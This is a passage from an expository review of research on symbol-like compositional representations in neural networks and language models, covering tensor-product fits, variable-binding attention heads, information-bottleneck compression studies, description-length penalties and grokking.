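A good fit also doesn't identify the scheme exactly. An equation with positions counted from both ends can fit a network that uses only positions counted from the left, because the extra information can go unused. Several rival proposals for binding in vectors are also special cases of the general equation above, so a DISCOVER fit can't establish which of them a network uses.

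The roles in these experiments were flat labels from a fixed list, and passivisation alone required 1,130 of them. A tensor product can in principle be recursive, with one whole structure filling a role in another, as "cats chase dogs" does in "Mary knows that cats chase dogs". McCoy and colleagues didn't test this, though it would be the clearest case of larger symbols built from smaller ones. A flat list has to grow as clauses are nested more deeply, which is the difficulty Fodor and Pylyshyn raised about sentences with two clauses.

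How the codes arise is also unknown, because the study analysed only fully trained networks. The random encoders described above were checks on the method. The study did not compare the letter networks or language models with untrained copies, although the researchers could have trained a new output stage on a frozen, untrained encoder, as they did with their artificial ones. Some of the structure might come from the architecture. The letter transformers, for instance, add a built-in position code to every letter even before training. GPT-OSS has no such position vectors, so this explanation works less well for the model with the most detailed evidence.

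### A circuit that uses variables

DISCOVER describes the vectors but not the computation that produces or uses them. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* starts from the computation, with a language for writing symbolic programs that a transformer could carry out. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for such a computation in models trained in the ordinary way.

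Their main task used meaningless word fragments. A model was given *iac, ilege, iac*, then *ptest, yi, ptest*, then *ks, ixe*, and had to supply the next item. The rule is ABA, so the answer is *ks*. Other prompts followed the rule ABB. Because the fragments were random, a model could not rely on having seen them together before. Llama 3.1 70B was right 95 per cent of the time after two examples.

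Yang and colleagues proposed that the model solves the task in three stages, each carried out by different attention heads.

1. **Abstraction.** In early layers, heads at the third item of each example find the earlier item that matches it. They pass on that item's place in the example and not the item itself, so *iac* and *ptest* both receive the code A.
2. **Induction.** In middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt look back at those third items and predict that the next variable is also A.
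3. **Retrieval.** In later layers, heads find the item in the unfinished example that has the code A, and the model outputs it.

To test the first stage, they paired the prompt above with one that follows ABB: *ilege, iac, iac*, then *yi, ptest, ptest*, then *ixe, ks*. The answer is again *ks*, and the third item of each example is the same fragment, but its variable is now B instead of A. If the heads pass on fragments, copying their activity at those items from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If they pass on variables, copying should make the model prefer *ixe*, which is the wrong answer to both prompts. Copying did shift the model's preference towards *ixe*.

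Similar swaps located the other two stages, in the predicted order. Switching off the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. When the researchers instead switched off the least important heads in the same layers, they had to switch off nearly all the heads in the model to get the same effect.

A classifier trained on the activity of the abstraction or induction heads could tell the two rules apart with over 98 per cent accuracy on fragments it had never seen. This is unusually direct evidence of a code that stays the same across surface forms. However, the heads' output retained traces of the particular fragments, so only part of the output encodes the variable.

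Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* traced the same stages in three model families. Copying a model's activity from one prompt to another with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent when the receiving prompt had no examples, and from 17 to 88 per cent when it had one. Copying activity from the induction stage worked even when the two prompts shared no tokens, which is evidence that this activity is reusable and that it affects the output.

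Yang and colleagues examined 13 models from four families. The Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were all nearly perfect after ten examples and had all three kinds of heads. The GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of abstraction heads. The difference might be due to model size or amount of training, although *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models (2025)* reports that even a two-layer model can learn abstract templates when its training data consist of them.

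The same three stages appeared in two harder tasks, letter-string analogies (based on the next or previous letter of the alphabet) and verbal analogies (based on synonyms or antonyms). But the tasks relied on partly different heads. The heads that mattered for the ABA and ABB rules tended to matter for letter strings too, but for verbal analogies the correlations were low or negative. The models seem to reuse the three-stage strategy more than they reuse the same heads.

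One could also describe the variable A more modestly, as a label meaning "same as the first item". Any token can still fill that role, and the model uses the label to look up whichever token currently fills it. But two variables in a three-item pattern are much more limited than Newell and Simon's symbols, which can be components of expressions of any size.

The circuit also avoids part of the binding problem, because *ks* and *ixe* have separate vectors. The model can add a tag for A to one and a tag for B to the other. Yang and colleagues assume, based on earlier research, that binding works roughly this way, but they do not test it.

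### Dispensable, implemented or approximated

Researchers have drawn three conclusions about symbols from the success of neural networks.

Eliminativists think theories of intelligence can do without symbols. They see a symbolic description of a network as a rough summary that often misleads, like a description of traffic as a fluid. Implementationalists, following Fodor and Pylyshyn, reply that a network can match the behaviour of a symbol system only by implementing one. Limitivism, which Smolensky set out in 1988, falls between the two. It holds that networks approach a symbol system under some idealisation, such as unlimited training or no noise, but that real networks only approximate one.

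McCoy and colleagues reject eliminativism because the role-filler equation predicts the effects of editing one part of a representation. Its predictions average 90 per cent accuracy across 31 kinds of edit, which a loose summary would be unlikely to achieve. They reject implementation because the accuracy falls short of 100 per cent, and a true symbol system would treat its symbols the same way every time. Their more direct argument is the full-stop result described at the start, in which the second network reconstructed sentences better from the equation's clean vectors than from the real activity it had trained on.

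The argument against eliminativism is the stronger of the two. An accuracy of 0.903 doesn't show whether the failed edits occur because GPT-OSS is only roughly symbolic or because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted the vectors imperfectly. The full-stop result avoids this problem, but it depends on a network that the researchers added. A representation that seems imprecise when judged by that network's output may still be useful to the language model, which has to predict the next sentence rather than reproduce the last one.

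The results from Yang and colleagues also leave open the choice between implementation and approximation. The leftover traces of particular fragments suggest approximation, but an implementationalist could answer that the traces are harmless if later stages read only the part of the activity that holds the variable. Yang and colleagues suggest looking at content effects, in which the subject matter of a problem changes how well people and language models reason about its logical form. If these effects come from the leftover traces, the approximation affects behaviour in the models, and perhaps in people as well.

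Neither study supports the older claim that networks need symbols built in. Yang and colleagues see their results as a partial vindication of Fodor and Pylyshyn because the models that could do the task had developed something like symbol processing, but those models learned it through training. Transformers do have some helpful built-in features, since attention compares items with one another and separates the information used to find an item from the information retrieved.

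### Compositional codes that do not generalise

If networks build their representations from reusable parts, they should handle new combinations well, just as someone who knows *purple* and *walrus* can understand "purple walrus" on first hearing. Many experiments have found that networks do this badly. In a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen, networks learned to translate English sentences into descriptions of their meaning. The networks often made mistakes when a word such as *hedgehog* appeared as an object but had appeared only as a subject in training.

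This result is compatible with DISCOVER's success on unseen pairs because the two experiments withheld the pairs from different learners. McCoy and colleagues withheld them only from the equation, and the networks had trained without those restrictions. Their result shows that a network's codes for combinations in its training data follow a common pattern, but not that the network would extend the pattern to new combinations.

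One suggested explanation is that networks may develop compositional codes only for the combinations in their training data. Word2vec illustrates this. Its vector for *king*, minus *man*, plus *woman*, is close to its vector for *queen*, although later work has questioned how reliably this arithmetic works. But word2vec is a lookup table, and training moves each vector separately into a position that fits the pattern. If *queen* had never appeared in the text, nothing would have moved its vector there, because the program has no rule for filling in a missing entry.

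If this is also true of other networks, it weakens the link between their codes and Schmidhuber's argument. A table whose entries follow a rule could be replaced by the rule, which would be shorter, but the network would still be storing the table. Its activity would look as though it were built from reusable parts, but it wouldn't use fewer weights, which was supposed to be the benefit of such parts.

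McCoy and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, and it can't fully explain what large language models do. The models that Yang and colleagues studied applied the ABA and ABB rules to random fragments that had almost certainly never occurred together in training. At least for simple rules like these, the models handle new combinations with the help of codes that don't depend on the items.

The failure could also lie in how a network uses its codes. It might form a regular code for *hedgehog* as an object, but its later layers might mishandle that code because they have never received it. DISCOVER could help distinguish these cases. Researchers would train a network without certain combinations, use the equation to predict the missing codes, and insert them. If the network then answered correctly, the fault would be in forming the codes; otherwise, it would be in the layers that read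 them.

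## Do networks compress their internal activity as they learn?

Schmidhuber attributes reusable codes to compression. If the relevant kind is activation compression, a network's activity should lose detail about the input during training and keep mainly what helps with prediction. Researchers have looked for this pattern since the mid-2010s, first in tiny classifiers and later in language models.

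### How much a code keeps

Mutual information is the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. For an input X and the activity Z that it produces,

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z).

H(X) is the average surprise of the input to someone who knows only how likely each input is. H(X|Z) is the average surprise that remains after that person sees the activity.

Suppose a network reads one of eight equally likely words and has to predict the next word, Y. After *cat*, *cow*, *dog* or *hen*, the next word is always *eats*. After *cup*, *coin*, *rock* or *key*, it is always *falls*. Identifying the input takes 3 bits, but only 1 of them helps to predict Y.

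In 1999, Naftali Tishby and two colleagues proposed a way to find codes that keep only the useful part. Their method, the information bottleneck, looks for the code that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z),

where β sets how much a bit about Y is worth relative to a bit about X. With β = 2, four possible codes compare as follows:

| What the activity keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
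| The exact word | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether it names an animal | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Whether it starts with *c* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The animal code has the lowest value. It is the sort of code Schmidhuber had in mind, because it is the same for *cat* and *hen*. If β were 0.5, keeping nothing would be best.

The ordinary training loss has no term for I(X;Z), though. A network that keeps the exact word predicts as well as one that keeps only the category, so the loss doesn't penalize the extra detail. If networks compress their activity anyway, something else in training must cause it.

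### The dispute over two phases

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that networks compress their internal activity as they learn. They trained small networks to give a yes-or-no answer to each of 4,096 inputs, and measured each layer's mutual information with the input and with the answer. For this measurement, they divided the range of each unit's activation, from −1 to 1, into 30 bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into.

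Training seemed to have a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the answer, followed by a much longer compression phase, in which they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to randomness in training, which estimates each step from a small sample of examples. Once the errors are small, they argued, random fluctuations outweigh the useful part of each step, so the weights drift and the layers lose irrelevant detail. They believed that compression largely explained why networks do well on new data.

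Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment and got the same two phases. Then they changed the activation function, the fixed function inside each unit, from tanh, which flattens out near −1 and 1, to ReLU, which has no upper limit and is common in practice. With ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training, with no compression phase.

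The difference comes from the bins. Tanh turns a total input of 3 into about 0.995 and a total input of 5 into about 0.9999. Both values fall in the top bin, so they count as identical in the measurement, although the next layer still receives two different numbers. As the weights grow during training, more activations end up in the top and bottom bins, and the measured information falls.

Saxe and colleagues also found compression when they computed each training step from all the training data, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause it. In other tests, some networks generalised without compressing, and others compressed without generalising well. When they gave networks a mixture of relevant and irrelevant inputs, information about the irrelevant ones fell while the network was fitting the data, not in a later phase, and total information about the input could still rise.

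Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that a tanh network without internal noise almost always gives different inputs different activations, though the differences may be tiny. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the true mutual information between the input and any layer's activations is therefore 12 bits throughout training. Since this value can't fall, the earlier experiments must have measured something other than mutual information.

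Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the earlier studies had measured clustering. During training, the activations for inputs with the same answer moved closer together, until many of them shared a bin. To make mutual information meaningful, the researchers added a little random noise to every hidden unit, which made very close activations hard to tell apart. The noise hardly changed how the networks worked, and on a standard test of handwritten digits, networks with a small amount of noise made 50 errors on average, the same as networks without it. Mutual information fell during training in only some of the noisy networks, but it always followed the amount of clustering.

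This result is useful for the question of symbols because the clusters show that the networks encode different inputs with the same consequence in nearly the same way. But these networks learned from labels, and the clusters corresponded to those labels.

When Saxe and colleagues submitted their paper, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the public review site that "the authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided estimation by training networks whose activations could take only 256 values, which let them calculate the mutual information exactly. The output layer compressed in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed in tanh networks, and none did in ReLU networks. So compression was not just a product of the bins, though training didn't produce it in every layer.

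Whether a network compresses also depends on the task. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), work from 2019 found that ReLU networks can compress when part of the input is irrelevant to the task. In transformers, each layer adds its result to the activity it received, which works against compression because earlier information tends to survive. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites evidence that even the late layers of language models hold very rich information.

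### A language model's path through training

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in language models. Binning every unit would need far too much memory in a model this large, so they used a coarser method:

1. Scale every activation vector to the same length, so that only its direction matters.
2. Choose 100 random directions as reference points.
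3. Divide one unit of weight among the reference points for each vector, with most of it going to the nearest ones.
4. Average these weights over all the text and calculate the entropy of the result, H(Z), which is high when the vectors point in many different directions.
5. Do the same for the vectors of one input token at a time, and average over tokens to get H(Z|X).

The difference H(Z) − H(Z|X) equals I(X;Z), because mutual information is symmetric. Conklin and colleagues averaged it over all the model's layers. They calculated I(Y;Z) the same way, grouping the vectors by the text that came next.

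The main model studied was OLMo2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The research institute Ai2 built it and publishes copies saved during training. On 10,000 passages from the web, the model's activity first gained information about the following text. Then, as the prediction loss began to level off, it slowly lost information about the input. This second phase took up most of training. The same pattern appeared with 50 reference points instead of 100 and with two other sets of text.

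The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the expansion but then fluctuated and moved away from the compressed state. A 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family also compressed little. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters have difficulty compressing their internal activity.

The Pythia models complicate this conclusion, because the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data also matters. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens and the small OLMo2 on 4 trillion, so the small Pythia had less to compress and the large one may have needed more training. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. It also implies that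 7 billion parameters is not a fixed threshold.

### How close to optimal?

Conklin and colleagues describe the trained models as approaching optimal compression. They plot the information a model's internal activity holds about what comes next, I(Y;Z), against the information it holds about the input, I(X;Z), and compare each model with the line where the two are equal. On that line, all the information the activity holds about the input helps predict what comes next.

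Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the line is looser than the true limit. In the eight-word example, if *eats* follows an animal word only 90 per cent of the time and *falls* follows it the other 10 per cent, with the reverse for objects, the animal code still takes 1 bit but provides only about 0.53 bits of information about the next word. The code falls well below the line even though it contains no useless detail. A model's distance from the line may therefore reflect the unpredictability of text rather than wasted information. They could calculate the true limit only for vocabularies of up to about 50,000 tokens.

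A second difficulty is that X should be all the preceding text, but most long passages occur only once, which leaves nothing to average. Conklin and colleagues instead used the last one to four tokens as X and the next one to four as Y. The model's vector depends on much more text than that, so when X is a single token, the activity could in principle hold more information about Y than about X. The line therefore isn't strictly a limit.

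The shortened input also makes a fall in I(X;Z) ambiguous. If a model learns to distinguish a river bank from a bank that lends money, its vectors for *bank* spread out, so H(Z|X) rises and the measured I(X;Z) can fall, even though the activity now holds more information about the whole text. This may explain some of the apparent forgetting. Conklin and colleagues found that better models devoted a smaller share of their activity to the current token and a larger share to the tokens just before it. Measured information also fell with three- and four-token contexts, but a shift towards text further back could also cause this.

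Across 47 models, the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, but only 0.07 with how well models follow precise instructions. A higher correlation in the paper, 0.76, is for how much information the activity carries about whether human raters preferred or rejected an answer. This is evidence that the content of a model's activity matters, not that compression does.

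### Expansion and consolidation

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied some of the same models with a different measure. They took the last layer's vector at the end of each of 15,000 passages and calculated how many directions the vectors effectively used. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the variation along direction *i*, the effective rank is

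exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

The rank is 2 when two directions have equal shares of the variation, and about 1.4 when one has 90 per cent and the other 10.

Li and colleagues found three phases during the training of OLMo and Pythia models. In a brief warm-up, the models' internal activity collapsed onto a few directions. It then expanded, and its effective rank grew two- or threefold. Finally, it consolidated: more of the variation became concentrated in a few directions, and the rank fell.

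The phases coincided with changes in what the models could do. During expansion, Pythia's predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in its training text, and the match peaked near the end of the phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mostly during consolidation, which Li and colleagues link to learning from longer contexts. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions rose in both phases. Li and colleagues describe these findings as "primarily correlational".

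They also reproduced the phases in a simple linear model trained on the usual prediction loss, but only when some tokens were much more frequent than others and the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. If either condition was missing, the activity expanded until it levelled off. The frequent tokens separated first, and the rare ones then had to reuse directions that were already strong. This suggests that limited space can cause consolidation, although a linear model is very different from a transformer.

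A test by Li and colleagues suggests that Pythia 1B depends on information spread over many weak directions, and that the directions that grow during consolidation do not hold its main codes. When they kept only the ten strongest directions, the model's accuracy on the science questions fell from 84 to 23 per cent. Removing the strongest directions instead made little difference.

The two accounts agree that activity in OLMo2 7B expands early and contracts later, but they disagree about how this depends on model size. Li and colleagues saw the three phases in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, whereas Conklin and colleagues found little compression in the small OLMo2 and none yet in Pythia 6.9B. Li and colleagues also saw signs that activity in OLMo2 7B might expand again late in training, which doesn't fit well with a steady approach to a limit.

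The measures can diverge because they respond to different changes. Stretching the vectors tenfold along one direction lowers the effective rank but loses no information, since dividing by ten along that direction restores the originals. A model could also lose information by merging all its vectors for *cat* and *hen*, while still using as many directions as before. Li and colleagues looked mainly at the last layer, while Conklin and colleagues averaged over the whole model. They found two related trends in the same training runs, but neither confirms the other in detail.

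### Categories like ours?

Measures of overall compression do not show what information the activity keeps. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared the vectors of more than 40 language models with the categories people use. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. People in those experiments had rated how typical each item was of its category; a robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

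The researchers grouped each model's vectors with k-means, which divides data into a chosen number of tight clusters. They then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The models' input vectors, which are the same for a given token in every context, averaged about 0.45, and the models' best layers averaged about 0.55. However, the paper's appendix lists no score above 0.29 for any individual model's input vectors, so the exact figures are uncertain.

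Model size made little difference in English. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters trained to fill in missing words, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Word2vec and the similar method GloVe scored about as well as the best layers of modern models. A deep network evidently isn't necessary to capture broad categories, which fits the earlier finding that word co-occurrence alone can produce a hierarchy of categories.

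For typicality, Shani and colleagues checked whether the vector for *robin* was closer to the vector for *bird* than the vector for *penguin* was. These are some of the correlations with human ratings, using fixed vectors:

| Model | Rosch, 1973 | Rosch, 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
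| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Most of the large language models were below 0.2. At the layers that matched human categories best, typicality correlations were often weaker still.

These low numbers suggest that the models' categories lack some of the internal structure that people's categories have. They aren't evidence that the models lack symbols, because a symbol for *bird* that applied equally to robins and penguins would give no information about typicality.

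### Did compression make them less human?

Shani and colleagues argue that language models compress aggressively and lose shades of meaning that people keep. They scored each grouping C of the items X by

I(X;C) + β × spread,

where the spread is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. Lower scores mean a more efficient grouping. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories for every number of clusters tested.

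I don't think this comparison supports the conclusion. K-means chooses its clusters to minimize spread, and people made the human categories without seeing the vectors. The human categories would probably score worse even if every word had a random vector.

Comparisons between models are more informative, and they suggest the opposite. Models like BERT had a smaller spread than the text-generating models at the same I(X;C), and they also agreed better with human categories. This was also true in the few model families that Shani and colleagues could match on training data. During the training of an earlier OLMo model, agreement with human categories rose quickly to about 0.45 and then more slowly, while the layer with the best agreement moved from near the end of the network towards the middle. Shani and colleagues interpret this move as a more efficient reorganisation, which would mean that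 efficiency and agreement with human categories improved together.

Some evidence supports their view. When they translated the items into four other languages, the vectors were more compressed than in English, and small models matched the human categories less well. But the models had also seen less text in those languages, which could explain both results. Typicality was also weaker in the layers that best matched the human categories than in the input vectors. This suggests a trade-off inside each model, though those layers also differ from the input vectors in how much context they include.

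### From less information to reusable parts

In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, a companion essay to the OLMo2 study, Conklin argues that compression should help a network handle new inputs. A code that discards whatever doesn't affect the next word has to represent inputs similarly if they have the same effect on that word. New inputs are then represented near familiar ones, so the network can respond to them sensibly. This is a good argument for expecting codes that stay the same across surface forms, and the clustering that Goldfeld and colleagues found is an example.

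Mutual information can't show whether a network's code is built from reusable parts, because it stays the same under any reversible relabelling. Suppose two networks represent ten nouns in ten roles. One has a shared code for each noun and each role, while the other has an arbitrary vector for each of the 100 pairs. If every pair is equally likely, both networks retain log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information about which pair they received. They also have the same information about anything that depends on the pair. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby treated this invariance as an advantage, since it let them compare layers whose units encode entirely different features.

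The collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw in small transformers suggests that compression can even destroy shared codes. A fully collapsed final layer would keep only the answer, so it would lie exactly on the line that Conklin and colleagues use for optimal compression. Yet it would no longer reflect what different answers have in common.

The timing also makes it hard to treat compression as the cause of learning, because in OLMo2 7B the loss had already dropped steeply before the activity began to contract. Compression might have helped the model develop later abilities, such as using longer contexts, or further training on more data might have produced both the compression and those abilities. Saxe and colleagues could separate compression from generalisation because they changed the networks, but they worked with small networks and did not check whether the compressed ones had more reusable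 codes.

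## What happens when compression pressure is changed?

To test whether compression pressure causes reusable codes to form, researchers have varied it across similar networks by changing the penalty on weights, the width of layers and the variety of training data. Most of these networks are tiny, and in many of the experiments, researchers measured how well the networks generalised but didn't look for codes inside them.

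### Counting the network's own bits

The most direct way to apply pressure is to add |H|, the length of the network's description, to its prediction loss. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) did this with small recurrent networks in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*. They wrote each network as a string of bits that lists its units, the function each unit applies, and the connections with their weights. More complicated functions take more bits. A unit that passes on its total input unchanged needs no bits for its function, while ReLU takes 4 bits and a step function takes 8.

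Each weight is a fraction of two whole numbers. The code for a whole number is a row of 1s as long as its binary form, then a 0, then the binary form. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is 1110101. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits, with one for the sign, five for the 2 and seven for the 5.

The standard penalties on weights depend instead on the weights' sizes, which L1 adds up directly and L2 squares first, so both penalise 0.02234 less than 0.1. But 0.02234 is 1,117/50,000, which takes 57 bits in this scheme, while 1/10 takes 13. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) point out in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* that a tiny weight with many digits can hold a lot of memorised information while adding almost nothing to the L1 or L2 penalty.

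A tiny change to a weight can add dozens of bits to |H|, so the penalty changes in jumps and has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Lan and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, starting with 125,000 random networks without hidden units. At each step, the algorithm compared two networks and replaced the worse one with a copy of the better one that had a random change, such as an extra unit or a different weight.

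The networks had to predict the next letter in artificial languages. In one language, every string is a run of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. After training on 500 strings with at most 22 *a*s, the winning network made no errors on the predictable letters of strings with 23 to 1,023 *a*s. Its single hidden unit added 1 for each *a*, subtracted 1 for each *b* and signalled the end of the string when the count reached zero. The researchers proved that this counting works for strings of any length. The best of the conventional recurrent networks they trained for comparison reached 99.8 per cent accuracy.

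Another language has as many *c*s as it has *a*s and *b*s together. The winning network used one counter for every letter that was not a *c*, instead of the more obvious solution of counting *a*s and *b*s separately. The two letters share a code because each one requires another *c*, like the ten words for daylight in the earlier example, which also shared a consequence. This code stays the same across surface forms, and the researchers traced its effect on every prediction. However, a running total is still far from being a symbol that combines with others by role.

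Strings with two kinds of bracket, such as "([])", require something closer to a hierarchy, because the network must track which brackets are open and in what order they opened. Lan and colleagues built a network by hand that stores this as a single base-3 number, with the digit 2 for a round bracket and 1 for a square one. After "([" the number is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Dividing 7 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so the next bracket to close is square. Once it closes, the number is 2, so the round bracket closes next.

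The search did not find this hand-built network or one as good. Its best network had a total description length of 148,497 bits, compared with 147,804 for the hand-built one. The failure was in the search, because description length did favour the hierarchical code here, though only by about half a per cent.

### Which penalties preserve a good solution

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, avoided the search problem by including one perfect network in the starting population. They then ran the genetic algorithm with a description-length penalty, with L1, with L2 and with no penalty. In the no-penalty condition, networks could be at most three times as long as the perfect one.

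They used six languages. Two consist of equal runs of letters (*a*s and *b*s, or *a*s, *b*s and *c*s), and two consist of matched brackets of one or two kinds. The fifth has nested sums such as "((1+1)+1)", and the sixth is a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs chase dogs". This table gives the percentage by which each final network's loss on test strings exceeded the best possible loss:

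| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal *a*s and *b*s | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Equal *a*s, *b*s and *c*s | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

(The negative figure is possible because the test set contains only part of an infinite language.)

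Under the other penalties, the search usually replaced the perfect network with one that fitted chance patterns in the training strings. In a second experiment, every network began as a copy of the perfect one and only the weights could change. The largest gap was 0.8 per cent with description length, 12.7 with L1, 39.3 with L2 and 38.4 with no penalty. Both experiments show which penalties preserve an existing good solution. The earlier search by Lan and colleagues, which began with random networks, is better evidence that the description-length penalty can also help to find one.

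The result for two kinds of bracket shows that the shortest description isn't always the correct rule. The architecture search shortened the network from 579 bits to 327, but the shorter network needed about 9 more bits to encode the training data and was slightly wrong on test strings. The second experiment found a perfect network of 490 bits, but its total for network and data was about 154 bits longer than the 327-bit network's. If the extra errors grew in proportion to the data, the perfect network would have the shorter total once there was about 19 times as much training data. Compression pressure therefore favours an exact structural code only when there is enough data for its savings on the data to outweigh its extra length.

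Abudy and colleagues also started gradient descent from perfect weights on the three languages where this was possible. With L1, L2 or no penalty, the networks moved away from those weights, their descriptions became far longer, and they did slightly worse on test strings, with gaps of up to 5 per cent. For equal *a*s and *b*s without a penalty, |H| rose from 274 bits to 5,524, while the test gap rose only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Much of the increase in |H| probably comes from training changing simple fractions to nearby complicated ones, which affects the network's description much more than its behaviour.

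### A penalty that gradient descent can follow

If gradient descent can't use |H|, a smoother penalty might work. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a penalty exists for transformers and that, as the transformers get larger, its minimum approaches the best compression any program could achieve, apart from a fixed number of bits. The paper's penalty is lower when many of the weights cluster around a few shared values.

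They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. All the networks below fitted the training strings perfectly.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Errors only | Not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Errors and description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Errors and description length | 870 | 100% |

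The hand-set network scored far better on the objective than the network that gradient descent found. In a smaller network, Shaw and colleagues traced part of the problem to the shared values, which merged into a single cluster early in training. Schmidhuber's argument needs both an objective that rewards short solutions and a training process that can find them. These experiments suggest that adding the right penalty doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

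### Weight decay and delayed generalisation

Ordinary training often includes a cruder form of pressure called weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Its effects are easiest to see in grokking, where a network learns its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones, then begins to get the new ones right much later.

The usual task is arithmetic on numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) used 113 numbers, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained small transformers on 20 or 30 per cent of the possible problems. To measure a network's complexity, they reduced its weight tables to their main patterns and rounded the weights. They kept only simplified versions whose loss stayed close to the original's, compressed them with an ordinary file-compression program, and used the size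 of the smallest file they could obtain as the measure.

With regularisation (a penalty or other constraint on the weights), complexity rose while the network memorised and fell as it began to generalise. Without regularisation, complexity stayed high and the network never generalised during the experiment. Because the researchers changed the regularisation themselves, the result is causal evidence that pressure on the weights can produce a general solution.

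That solution contains a reusable code. According to *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), the network gradually arranges the numbers in a circle after it has memorised the training examples. Addition then works like turning a dial, and the network can use the same position for 50 in every sum that includes 50. A memorised table needs a separate entry for each of the 12,769 pairs. The circle is a continuous code, though, rather than a set of discrete labels.

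Whether the final network is simpler depends partly on how researchers measure it. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) used a count related to the number of separate linear pieces in the network's function. The count fell between memorisation and generalisation on all three tasks, then rose again for a while on one of them. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) also found that several measures of complexity fell together, but described the link to how transformers train as a hypothesis. When DeMoss and colleagues only rounded the weights, without reducing the tables to their main patterns, they could not detect the fall in complexity in networks trained with weight decay on addition or subtraction. They also point out that weight decay keeps weights small but doesn't guarantee a simple network, because small weights can still have many meaningful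 digits.

Even if the final network is simpler, training may have reached it for some reason other than a preference for simplicity. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) reports that weight settings that generalise fill a much larger volume than settings that memorise. Training that moves among settings that fit the data would then probably end at one that generalises, just because those settings fill more of the space. This explanation may conflict less with a preference for simplicity than it seems to, because solutions that fill more of the space also have shorter descriptions, as explained earlier. A solution that fills a thousandth of the space takes about 10 bits to describe, and one that fills a millionth takes about 20.

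Speed matters too. Song and Ye (2026) asked *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* and found that many small transformers learned modular division without a memorisation phase, even when they had room to memorise all the training answers. To see how long memorisation takes, they trained the same networks on random answers. Their fitted formula is

T = 12.07 × e^(11.11*f*),

where T is the number of passes through the data and *f* is the share of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. If the answers fill a tenth of the capacity, memorising them takes about 37 passes, and if they fill half, it takes about 3,100. A small network often finds the general rule before it could finish memorising, while a large one memorises first and generalises later.

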